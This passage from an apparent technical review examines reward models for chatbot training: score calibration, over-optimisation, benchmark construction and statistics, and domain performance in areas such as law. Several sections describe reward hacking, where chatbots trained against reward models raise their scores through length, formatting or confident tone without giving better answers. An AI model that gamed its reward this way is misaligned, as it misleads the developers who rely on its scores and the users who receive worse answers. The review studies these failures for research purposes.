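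Reward scores can also be on different scales in different domains. In the best-of-16 example, the legal scores vary twice as much as the coding scores because they contain more error. Reinforcement learning on the raw scores would have a stronger effect on legal answers, where the scores are least informative. Balashankar and colleagues replace each score with the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that it beats, counting ties as half. They call this the calibrated reward, though "calibrated" here doesn't mean that confidence matches accuracy. It puts all domains on the same scale, and they report that it reduces reward hacking, in which a chatbot raises its score without giving better answers. It doesn't change the order of answers to the same prompt, so a confident medical answer would still get the higher reward.

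Over-optimisation begins when the chatbot's score keeps rising but its answers stop improving. Bai and colleagues tested for it by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained the chatbot against one model and used the other as a check. The two models gave similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the one used in training began to give higher average scores. Larger reward models were more robust. Both halves had the same task mix, so if crowdworkers had rarely asked about law, both models would probably have made similar errors there, and this check would have missed them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may share faults.

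They also found that accuracy fell when both answers in a pair had high scores. Good answers are harder to tell apart, less common in the training data, and closer together in score. Reinforcement learning moves the chatbot's answers towards high scores, where the reward model is least accurate.

Some developers try to measure how uncertain a score is and penalise uncertain ones. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for doing so, including ensembles, which are groups of reward models or final layers trained from different starting points. When the members disagree, the developer treats the score as uncertain. This should help where a domain has too few examples, because the members then have little data to make them agree. It would not help in the medical example, where every member would learn the same weight for a confident tone from the coding pairs and so agree on the wrong medical answer.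 *RewardUQ* found that model size and the choice of starting model affected the results most.

### Gains and errors by kind of task

Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning step. Llama generated eight answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair. The researchers then tested the trained model on six benchmarks.

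| Benchmark | Before training | Trained with ArmoRM | Trained with WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 83.6 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 49.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 48.0 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.7 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| Alpaca Eval 2.0 (open-ended writing) | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Arena Hard (open-ended writing) | 55.7 | 57.7 | 63.5 |

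WildReward improved open-ended writing by about 8 points but general knowledge by only 0.9. ArmoRM, which was trained on preference pairs, improved general knowledge by 2.3 points, so a larger gain was possible. This fits the idea that a reward model trained on users' reactions learns more about what people like than about what is true. But the two reward models differ in many other ways, and the table gives only one result for each. The table also covers only the end of training, and detecting over-optimisation would require scores from several stages.

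*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tested how often best-of-n selection picked a good answer in one specialised domain, role-play. The test had 500 questions with 5 to 10 answers each, and a random choice was good 25.5% of the time. A standard Bradley-Terry model trained only on role-play data picked a good answer 48.6% of the time, and adding an equal amount of general data raised this to 51.2%. In the *DMoERM* experiment described earlier, adding other kinds of data lowered role-play accuracy. The results may differ because the general data covered more subjects, or because the training set was twice as large.

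The most direct evidence about overrated answers by task comes from Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*. They compared reward model scores with the Elo ratings that Arena calculates from its visitors' votes. Some chatbots scored much higher than their ratings justified, and these had all had preference optimisation, the kind of training that can teach a chatbot to exploit a reward model. For one of them, a small Gemma model, they measured how far a Skywork reward model overstated its chance of beating GPT-4o-mini. Their measure is

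mismatch = |predicted win rate − win rate implied by Elo| / largest possible error.

The mismatch was 0.89 for factual questions, 0.74 for code, 0.54 for creative writing, 0.41 for following instructions and 0.32 for maths. If people preferred the two chatbots equally often, 0.89 would mean that the reward model predicted the Gemma model would win about 95% of the time, and 0.32 would mean 66%. Prompts outside these categories, which would include many everyday questions, had a mismatch of 0.88, so the reward model was about as unreliable on them as on factual questions.

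These differences may be partly an artefact of the ratings. Zhu, Tan and colleagues describe a single Elo rating for each chatbot and mention no separate ratings by category. If the Gemma model is better at factual questions than its overall rating suggests, some of the measured error in that category is not real.

They also tested whether correcting each category separately works better than applying one correction to all. They added a constant to the Gemma model's scores to bring its win rate into line with Elo, relabelled the pairs accordingly and trained the reward model further on them. With one constant for all prompts, average accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.9% to 71.4%. With a separate constant for each category, it reached 72.3%, with the largest additional gains in chat (1.7 points) and maths (1.3 points). The chat result is uncertain because an apparently identical run with one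 constant, elsewhere in the paper, scored 1.4 points higher on chat than the run in this comparison.

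## What general reward model benchmarks show by domain

Public benchmarks test a reward model on answers whose ranking is already known and report its accuracy on several subsets. These scores are limited evidence of whether a lack of feedback makes reward models weak in particular domains, because most subsets test a skill, such as spotting factual errors or refusing harmful requests, and hardly any test a domain such as law or cooking. Subsets also differ in difficulty because benchmark builders choose which wrong answers to include, so a low score on one may only mean that its wrong answers were harder to spot.

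### How RewardBench 2 is built

The original RewardBench pairs each prompt with one better and one worse answer. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes its four subsets: chat, hard chat, safety, and a reasoning subset that combines maths, coding and instruction following. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), each of the 1,865 prompts has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the original.

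| Subset | Prompts | The correct answer | Where the wrong answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Is accurate | Ordinary mistakes, and mistakes that models made on instruction |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | Answers that break the rule |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right result | Ordinary wrong solutions |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a risky request, fully or partly | Answers that comply |
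| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answers to a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several right answers | Wrong answers |

A model passes a prompt if it scores the correct answer above all three wrong ones. Ties prompts have several right answers (for example, "name a colour of the rainbow"), so a model instead earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the gaps among the right ones.

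The final score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores. Because the subsets differ in size, one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

The way the builders produced the answers limits what each subset can measure. In Safety, the correct answer is always a refusal, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score. In Factuality, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 labeled the answers, and Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of cases where the two models disagreed. If neither model knew that the statute in the tenant's letter had been repealed, the letter could be included in the test as an accurate answer.

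Scores on prompts with four answers are not directly comparable with scores on pairs. If a reward model passes 66% of prompts, it has ranked one, two or three wrong answers above the correct one on each of the other 34%, so its accuracy on the individual pairs is between 66% and 89%.

### Whether the test inherits WildChat's task mix

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 (1,313 of 1,865) come from real users, and Malik and colleagues obtained them through WildChat. These prompts make up the Factuality, precise instruction following, maths and Focus domains. The Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a chatbot should decline, and the researchers wrote the Ties prompts.

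The benchmark probably preserves only part of WildChat's task mix. The researchers rated prompts for quality, sorted them with a topic classifier, collected about 3,000 good ones in their chosen areas, and cut these to 1,865 after further checks. The size of each subset therefore reflects what they wanted to test. Maths makes up 10% of the prompts and 17% of the final score, compared with 3% of ChatGPT messages in the OpenAI figures.

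The topics in Factuality and Focus may still resemble WildChat's, except for what the quality filter removed, which probably included many short everyday questions. The benchmark groups prompts by skill, so the published subset sizes don't show how many concern law, health or the household.

Reward models such as WildReward share a source with RewardBench 2 because they also learned from WildChat. Most of the benchmark's prompts were unreleased, so WildReward is unlikely to have seen them, but the same kind of people wrote them. A good score would therefore be weak evidence of how well the model handles prompts from people who would never visit a research site.

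### Margins of error for a slice

If a reward model gets a share p of n independent prompts right, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

At an accuracy of 80%, a 95% margin of error of 5 points requires 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.05², or about 246 prompts. With 124 prompts the margin is 7 points, and halving it to 3.5 would require four times as many.

By this measure, an 80% score on RewardBench 2 has a margin of error of 3.5 points for Focus and 6.2 for precise instruction following. On RM-Bench, the margin ranges from 3.4 points for maths (529 prompts) to 6.9 for chat (129 prompts), with safety (441) and code (228) in between. Two models whose chat scores differ by 3 points may well be equally good.

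Testing both models on the same prompts allows a sharper comparison, because the difference in their accuracy depends only on the prompts that exactly one of them gets right. If, on 160 prompts, model A alone is right on 20 and model B alone on 8, the difference is 7.5 points. The test statistic is (20 − 8) / √(20 + 8) = 2.3, which is significant at the 5% level even though the two models' separate margins overlap. Benchmark tables usually give only totals, so this comparison requires each model's results on individual prompts.

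### Scores by subset on RewardBench 2

The table compares three fine-tuned reward models with two general models used as judges, all from 2025 or earlier. The last column shows the difference between each model's highest and lowest subset scores.

| Model | Precise instructions | Maths | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 | 32.1 |
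| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 50.0 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 72.9 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 78.4 | 46.4 |
| QRM, Gemma 2 27B | 37.2 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 76.7 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 | 47.6 |

All five scored lowest on precise instruction following, as did all 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list. A plausible reason is that the test uses unusual rules, such as answering without the letter u. Few people make such requests, and a voter might not notice if an answer broke the rule. Lack of feedback is an unlikely reason, since LMArena labelled 21% of its prompts as instruction following.

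The gaps between a model's subset scores reflect both its weaknesses and differences in difficulty, so a model that scores 98% on Focus and 66% on precise instructions isn't necessarily a third worse at the latter. Comparing two models on the same subset avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the best Skywork model by 12 points on maths and lost to it by 18 on Focus. A general model that can solve the problem itself has an advantage in maths, while the Skywork model had trained on millions of pairs that may have taught it to penalise off-topic answers.

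Newer work has barely raised the average. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a general model packaged evaluation instructions, reports 85.0% on RewardBench 2 with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, against 84.1% for the older Skywork model. A 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 82.9% with the same method. The comparison gives no subset scores, so the averages could hide gains in some skills and losses in others. Smaller judges can still be very uneven. An 8-billion-parameter judge in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) scored 43.9% on Factuality and 85.0% on its best subset.

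### Training data or starting model

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models, varying the starting model and the training data. The Tulu mix has 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged, and the Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives the best result for each combination of two starting models and three sets of training data.

| Starting model | Training data | Factuality | Maths | Safety | Focus |
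|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| | Skywork | 62.5 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| | Both | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1 | 64.5 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| | Skywork | 60.6 | 71.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| | Both | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 |

With the Llama model, switching from Tulu to Skywork data lowered Factuality by 13 points and raised Focus by 16. Both changes are several times larger than chance would produce. The Skywork mix is less than a third the size of the Tulu mix, so the amount of data cannot explain the gain in Focus. The combined data scored nearly as high as the better mix on each skill, which suggests that a developer can fix a weakness in one skill without losing much in the other. The combined data scored lower on maths than either mix alone, but the gap was at most 5 points and could be due to chance,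 since the test had 183 prompts.

The maths results only weakly support Malik and colleagues' conclusion that the starting model matters far more than the training data. With Tulu data, Qwen beat Llama by a single prompt out of 183. Qwen's best maths score beat that of a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B by only three prompts. The clearest support is Qwen's 10-point lead over the 8-billion-parameter Llama model when both were trained on the combined data, but that lead is about as large as the margin of error on the difference.

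The two Skywork V2 models in the previous table allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same size and come from the same effort to curate 26 million pairs. The Llama-based model scored 16 points higher on precise instructions, a gap of about three standard errors, but the two scored almost the same on maths. Both models had the same task mix in their training data, so it probably can't explain the gap. The skills of the starting models are a more likely explanation, so a low subset score alone is weak evidence that users gave too little feedback on that type of task.

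### Style and substance on RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model judges answers by their content or their style. The original answers are long and use Markdown, and a language model rewrites each one as long plain text and as short text. Each prompt has a good and a bad answer in all three styles, which makes nine pairings. The good answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairings, the same style as the bad answer in Normal pairings, and the plainer style in Hard pairings. Because the nine pairings reuse the same two answers, the 1,161 comparisons from 129 chat prompts provide far less evidence than 1,161 separate prompts would.

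In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on the Skywork mix, starting from Gemma 2 9B. It scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. On Hard it did worse than guessing, often preferring the wrong answer because it was longer or better formatted. Length and formatting were misleading cues in a real model, like the cue in the earlier two-domain example. Earlier work they cite found that longer answers win only 56 to 63% of the pairs in open preference datasets, so training seems to have turned a mild tendency into a strong one.

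Reducing the style bias can lower accuracy in one domain while barely changing the average. Wang and colleagues reweighted the training pairs, which raised the Hard score by 14.2 points, lowered the Easy score by 14.0 and left the overall score almost unchanged. But accuracy fell sharply on the safety prompts that a chatbot should answer. They traced most of that drop to a small class of training pairs.

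Published scores by domain are hard to combine because sources may calculate the overall score differently. The Qwen-based Skywork model scored 80.6% on chat, 75.0% on maths and 73.6% on code in the CodeScaler experiment, while *Skill-RM* reports 82.6% overall for the same model. If 82.6% were the plain average of the four domains, the score on the fourth, safety, would have to be an impossible 101%, whereas an average over all prompts would require a believable 97%. The two sources either averaged differently or ran the test differently.

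### A paired test for small slices

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, propose a test that can find faults in a small slice. It asks whether realistic changes to a prompt or answer make a reward model less confident in the better answer:

1. Calculate the model's confidence in the better answer of each pair, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. Change every pair in one way, for example by adding typos to the prompt or reformatting the answers, and calculate the confidence again.
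3. Take the drop in confidence for each pair, and divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. The result is the effect size.
4. Flip the signs of the drops at random many times, and count how often chance alone gives an average drop as large as the real one.

A reward model fails if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a limit the tester chose. Testing ten kinds of change would produce false alarms, so Zang and colleagues adjust the results to limit the share of failures due to chance.

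The test statistic is the effect size times √n. On 124 pairs, an effect size of 0.15 gives 1.67, which is just significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. A slice that can only estimate accuracy to within 7 points can therefore still reveal a small but consistent loss of confidence. A developer could run the test separately on legal and coding pairs to see whether typos affect the reward model's judgements more in one domain than the other. But because the test measures robustness, a reward model that is confidently wrong about tenancy law both with and without typos would pass.

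### Forty-nine scenarios in RMB

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) divides real prompts more finely. The prompts are all in English and mostly from WildChat. The benchmark has 37 helpfulness scenarios, grouped into 12 tasks such as translation, code and role-play, and 12 harmlessness scenarios. It contains more than 18,000 pairs of answers from 14 language models.

GPT-4 produced the labels by listing five features that a good answer to the prompt should have, then scoring each answer out of five. Human annotators agreed with these labels on 75.4% of a sample of helpfulness pairs. On the full set, 12 of the 19 systems on the leaderboard matched GPT-4 more often than that. Among the top systems, a higher score may therefore mean closer agreement with GPT-4 rather than better judgement of what people want.

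The leading models were fairly consistent across the 12 helpfulness tasks. Some, such as Llama 3.1 70B, were less consistent on translation, and models that judged translation poorly tended to do well on questions with a supplied source text. Scores varied much more across the harmlessness scenarios. Models did well on non-violent crime and specialised advice but poorly on privacy and intellectual property. On sex-related prompts, some models scored above 70% and others did worse than guessing. A good score on specialised advice probably means that a model prefers cautious answers, which is a different skill from distinguishing correct legal advice from incorrect.

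Zhou and colleagues argue that a reward model can hardly be good at judging both helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two rankings had a correlation of −0.57 among the top ten models. Choosing the top ten by overall score can create such a correlation by itself, since a model that is weak on one must be strong on the other to qualify. The lowest-ranked of all 19 models are weak on both.

On RMB, the smaller judges in *RM-OPD* suggest a trade-off between code and safety. Qwen2.5 7B, used as a judge, scored 78.4% on safety pairs and 77.0% on code pairs. RM-R1, a reward model built on it, scored 75.7% on safety and 82.0% on code, so training on judgements raised the code score by 5 points and lowered the safety score by almost 3. The gap between domains can be larger when a model must pick the best of several answers. The *RM-OPD* model that did best on code scored 11 points higher on code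 than on safety when comparing pairs, and 19 points higher when choosing the best answer from a list.

### Fourteen exam subjects

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing reward models by subject. It used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. Llama 3.1 8B wrote many solutions to each question, and a reward model chose one. The choice counted as right if the solution reached the correct answer, so the test involves no human preferences.

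The study compared four kinds of reward model. Two give a score directly, one to the whole solution and one to each step. The other two write an assessment before giving a verdict, again on the whole solution or on each step. Among the models that score directly, the one that scores each step did better in maths than the one that scores the whole solution, as earlier research had found. This advantage disappeared across the 14 subjects. The model that wrote an assessment of the whole solution was best overall and did not fall notably behind in any subject.

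Lee and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. A step-by-step scorer rejects a solution after one bad step, even if a later step corrects it, and longer solutions give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, it will reject about 10% of good five-step solutions and 45% of good thirty-step ones. The step labels also came from a language model, because paying experts to check each step in law or medicine is expensive. When the researchers deliberately added errors to the step labels in maths, the model that scored steps directly got much worse.

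Long solutions could therefore make a reward model look weak in a subject, whatever feedback it had received. Across subjects, the step-by-step assessor improved less on a simple majority vote where solutions were longer (correlation −0.61). The correlations for the other three models were between −0.06 and 0.40, which could be due to chance with only 14 subjects.

The single-subject training results are the most relevant to a skewed task mix. Models that scored directly did much worse when trained only on their own subject than when trained on all 14. The full training set includes that subject's own examples, so the improvement must come from the other subjects. Models that wrote assessments lost little from single-subject training, and sometimes gained, so they seem to need fewer examples. But they are slower, and the best one took over 100 times as long per solution as a direct scorer.

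These results suggest that training data from large subjects can make a reward model more competent in small ones, at least when all of them are judged by whether the answer is correct. The same researchers found that written assessments also beat direct scores on separate medical and legal exams.

### Code and writing, where feedback is plentiful

Coding makes up about a quarter of Arena's votes, so it is a good place to check whether plentiful feedback brings competence. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a version of Arena in which voters can run the two programs before choosing. Over five months they collected more than 14,000 conversations, including some from 15 volunteer experts. They built a benchmark called BigCodeReward from the 4,731 votes on conversations with at least two turns and some running code.

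A judge must predict whether the voter preferred the first program, preferred the second or called it a draw, so uniform guessing scores 33%. Zhuo and colleagues tested 15 general models, once with the code alone and once with its results added, such as error messages or screenshots. The table shows one of the best closed models and the best open one.

| Kind of program | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, code only | With results | Qwen2.5-VL 72B, code only | With results |
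|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web design | 61.2 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Games | 58.5 | 63.7 | 58.8 | 68.8 |
| Creative coding | 69.5 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 71.6 |
| Diagrams | 54.4 | 63.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
| Scientific computing | 56.6 | 62.7 | 57.4 | 63.7 |
| Problem solving | 57.3 | 64.2 | 52.2 | 63.1 |
| All votes | 59.7 | 64.1 | 58.7 | 66.2 |

With 4,731 votes, the margin of error on the overall scores is only 1.4 points, so the gains from showing judges the results are real. The judges had apparently lacked information about what the programs did, and more votes would not have supplied it. But two of the 15 models did much worse when shown results, including InternVL3 78B, which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

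Without results, all 15 models did best on creative coding, the category where taste presumably matters most. GPT-4o scored 67.1% there and 43.8% on problem solving. One possible reason for the gap is that when both programs solve a problem, voters may call it a draw, while a judge picks a winner.

These results are limited evidence about reward models, because none of the 15 judges was a reward model trained on votes. Zhuo and colleagues cite studies in which people often misjudged whether code was correct until they ran it, and most Arena voters see only text. Coding votes may therefore be less reliable than we would expect from their number. The hypothetical programmers described earlier, who caught most mistakes by running the code, would give better feedback than average.

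Code scores also depend heavily on which response pairs a benchmark uses. The Qwen-based Skywork model scored 14 points higher on correctness in the *Themis* tests than on code in RM-Bench. Reward models are still not uniformly good at judging code, despite the large number of coding votes.

Writing also gets almost 12% of Arena's votes, but a writing benchmark has no test suite to supply labels and must rely on someone's taste. RMB uses GPT-4's scores as labels for its generation, rewriting, summarising and role-play tasks, and the top models do about as well on these as on code. In earlier experiments with human preferences, *DMoERM* reached only 58% on text creation, even when it trained on nothing else. The two results are compatible if reward models have learned to predict GPT-4's scores for writing better than people's preferences.

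### Benchmark scores and results in use

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 predicts how useful a reward model is. They had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from a weaker chatbot, and the average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results on other tests. The maths subset predicted results in maths and coding especially well.

Reinforcement learning gave different results. Researchers used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training.

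| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Chatbot's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the chatbot, trained on prompts like those in the reinforcement learning | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same model family, trained only on the Skywork mix | 65.6 and 66.7 | 57.0 and 58.5 |
| Different model family (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models. Among the rest, those with the highest benchmark scores helped least, because they came from a different model family. The middle row is relevant to the task mix because its two reward models scored well on the benchmark but were trained on different prompts from the chatbot, which ended up 1 to 4 points lower. Some of that gap may be due to the answers, since the Tulu mix includes answers from the chatbot's own model family. If the prompts explain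 the rest, a mismatch between training data and use can lower a chatbot's quality in a way that a general benchmark would not detect.

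## Reward models in law, medicine, civic matters and everyday tasks

General benchmarks show little about how well a reward model would judge the tenant's letter or advice about a child's fever, but researchers have built separate benchmarks for law and medicine. The legal results suggest that missing knowledge is a bigger problem than a shortage of legal preference pairs. In the best-controlled medical experiment, training on examples of one kind of error made a reward model much better at spotting it. The evidence for civic information and household tasks is only indirect.

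### How LegalRewardBench chose its pairs

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 preference pairs in Chinese, covering 41 kinds of legal task at five levels. The last column shows how much longer the preferred answers are than the rejected ones, on average.

| Level | Pairs | Typical tasks | Extra length of preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | Reciting a statute, spotting a legal error | 3% |
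| Understanding | 228 | Summarising a judgment, extracting a timeline | 18% |
| Analysis | 377 | Judicial exam questions, weighing evidence | 48% |
| Decision | 296 | Predicting a sentence or the outcome of a case | 88% |
| Writing | 124 | Drafting an indictment or a defence pleading | 14% |

They built the pairs in five steps:

1. About 30 language models answered the queries. Except in writing tasks, they had to set out their analysis before the final answer.
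2. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each query, which is a list of the points a good answer must contain.
3. Simple rules scored the answers that are easy to check. A predicted prison sentence, for example, started with 100 points and lost one for every month of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all the other answers against the rubrics.
4. The researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10%, provided the better one ranked in the top half.
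5. Five master's students in law compared the answers in each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the student agreed with the automatic scores.

One question is about what an authority should do if a company doesn't pay a 70,000 yuan fine. In both answers, the authority should demand payment in writing, add a daily surcharge and then go to court. The preferred answer gives the surcharge as 3% a day, up to the amount of the fine, while the rejected one gives only "a specified proportion". A judge who doesn't know the rule can see that the preferred answer is more specific, but can't tell that it is correct.

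Two people independently judged each pair in a 5% sample and agreed 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. Agreement was 96% on writing and 65% on analysis. The sample has at most a few dozen pairs per level, so much of this difference may be chance. The students also saw Gemini's reasons for its scores on writing tasks, which could explain the high agreement there.

The last step probably makes the benchmark easier for general models. For most tasks, the benchmark keeps a pair only if a law student and Gemini prefer the same answer. It therefore excludes pairs where Gemini misjudges the law and the student notices, which would be the best test of whether a general model can judge legal answers.

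### Results by level

Huang and colleagues tested 38 models, including general models as judges and fine-tuned reward models. The table shows the accuracy of eight of them.

| Model | Kind | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General | 91.8 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 93.0 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 73.0 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
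| Qwen3 235B | General | 88.4 | 73.3 | 84.1 | 77.9 | 80.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron 8B BRRM | Fine-tuned | 78.4 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuned | 77.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 72.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | General | 76.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 | 75.7 |
| LegalOne 8B | General, with legal training | 83.5 | 65.8 | 80.1 | 73.8 | 54.8 | 74.7 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 68.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 63.7 | 70.9 |

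Fourteen general models scored higher than the best fine-tuned reward model. Most models did worst on understanding and writing, although each writing score is based on 124 pairs and has a margin of error of about 7 points.

GPT-5.5 scored highest on knowledge but lower on decisions than the much smaller Qwen3 8B. In nearly half of the decision pairs (137 of 296), the task is to give a prison sentence in months. A model can recall the criminal code correctly and still poorly estimate the sentences that Chinese judges hand down.

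LegalOne, a language model trained for legal work, scored 7 points higher than Qwen3 8B on knowledge but 16 points lower on writing, where it was barely better than chance. Legal training seems to have helped it recognise correct statements of law, but not good legal drafting.

### Do general preferences transfer to law?

Huang and colleagues conclude from the ranking that general preferences hardly transfer to law, and suggest that a lack of good legal preference data is the cause. But the ranking does not separate the effect of preference training from that of model size, because the fine-tuned reward models have at most 8 billion parameters and the leading general models are probably far larger.

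A fairer test compares each reward model with the general model it started from. The results allow seven such comparisons, if the reward models' names correctly identify their starting models.

| Starting model | Accuracy as a judge | Reward model built on it | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.69 | Skywork V2 | 78.14 | +2.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.69 | Nemotron BRRM | 78.25 | +2.56 |
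| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.36 | Skywork V2 | 70.85 | +3.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.36 | RM-RB2 | 68.90 | +1.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.36 | Older Skywork model | 67.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.20 | Skywork V2 | 71.37 | +15.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.78 | RM-R1 | 68.22 | +2.44 |

The reward model was ahead in six of the seven comparisons. Training on general preferences therefore seems to have helped with legal answers, usually by 2 or 3 points and by far more in the smallest model. Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so any one of the smaller leads could be due to chance. Qwen3 8B scored 76.6% when judging without extended reasoning, which would cut Skywork's lead over it to 1.5 points.

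Part of the gain may come from a preference for longer answers. The Llama-based Skywork model beat its starting model by 7.3 points on analysis and 6.9 on decisions, the two levels where the preferred answers are much longer than the rejected ones. On knowledge and understanding, where the lengths are closer, it gained little or nothing, and on writing it lost 1.6 points. The Qwen-based Skywork model also gained most on analysis and decisions. A reward model that favours long answers could improve on these two levels without learning anything about legal reasoning. Comparing only pairs of similar length would help test this.

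### Missing knowledge and missing data

From the 4-billion to the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, accuracy rose by 16.5 points on knowledge and 11.7 on writing, but by only 2 to 3 points on each of the other three levels. These results suggest that small judges do badly on the knowledge pairs because they know less law than larger ones. Giving Qwen3 8B the reference answer raised its accuracy on those pairs from 76.5% to 88.4%, so it could usually recognise the better answer once it had the relevant law.

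It is less clear whether legal preference pairs can supply the same knowledge. Huang and colleagues collected about 39,000 of them, 33,000 from judicial exams and 6,000 from LegalDelta, an existing legal dataset. For each query, they sampled six answers from two language models, had GPT-5.2 score them against a reference answer, and paired the best with the worst. They used the pairs to train two kinds of reward model, one that gives a score directly and one that writes a judgement first.

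| Starting model | Before training, as a judge | Direct score, 6,000 pairs | Direct score, 39,000 pairs | Written judgement, 6,000 pairs | Written judgement, 39,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7 | 68.4 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.8 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 63.8 | 70.8 |

The change ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 7, and Huang and colleagues call the gains limited and inconsistent. The larger dataset did better than the smaller one in three of the four comparisons, so a shortage of legal pairs may be part of the problem. But the datasets also differ in content, since most of the larger one comes from exams.

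The comparison with Skywork is harder to reconcile with the idea that general preferences don't transfer. Skywork V2 and the direct-score model in the table both started from Qwen3 8B. Skywork V2 reached 78.1% after training on 26 million mostly general pairs, while the direct-score model reached 73.0% after training on 39,000 legal pairs. The amounts of data differ too much for a clean test of general against legal pairs, but the general reward model was the better choice for a developer picking between the two.

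The results by level only partly fit the explanation that the models lack knowledge. The best legal reward model, which writes judgements and started from Qwen3 8B, gained 7 points on understanding and 4 to 5 on analysis, decisions and writing, but lost 2 on knowledge. This would be expected if preference pairs teach a model to compare answers but teach it little law. However, Qwen2.5 7B gained 11 to 14 points on knowledge when trained to give a direct score. Exam pairs contain correct and incorrect statements of law, so a model that starts with less legal knowledge could learn some from them. Qwen2.5 7B may also have known the law already but used it badly when prompted.

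The size-matched comparison and the training results weaken the claim that skewed feedback explains poor legal judgement. If a lack of legal pairs were the main problem, training on 39,000 of them should have helped consistently. However, GPT-5.2, not lawyers, labelled the pairs, and the experiment did not add them to a reward model that already had broad training, which is what most developers would do.

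*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also compared general and legal reward models in Chinese, using each to pick answers from a pool generated by several chatbots. On tests of whether an answer gets the parties, facts, statutes and decision right, the answers picked by a general Skywork model averaged 68.0, while those picked by a model trained on legal pairs averaged 66.3. The legal model was better at recognising the style of judicial documents, with 81.8% accuracy against 78.5%. Legal data thus helped most with document style, which a general reward model has had little chance to learn.

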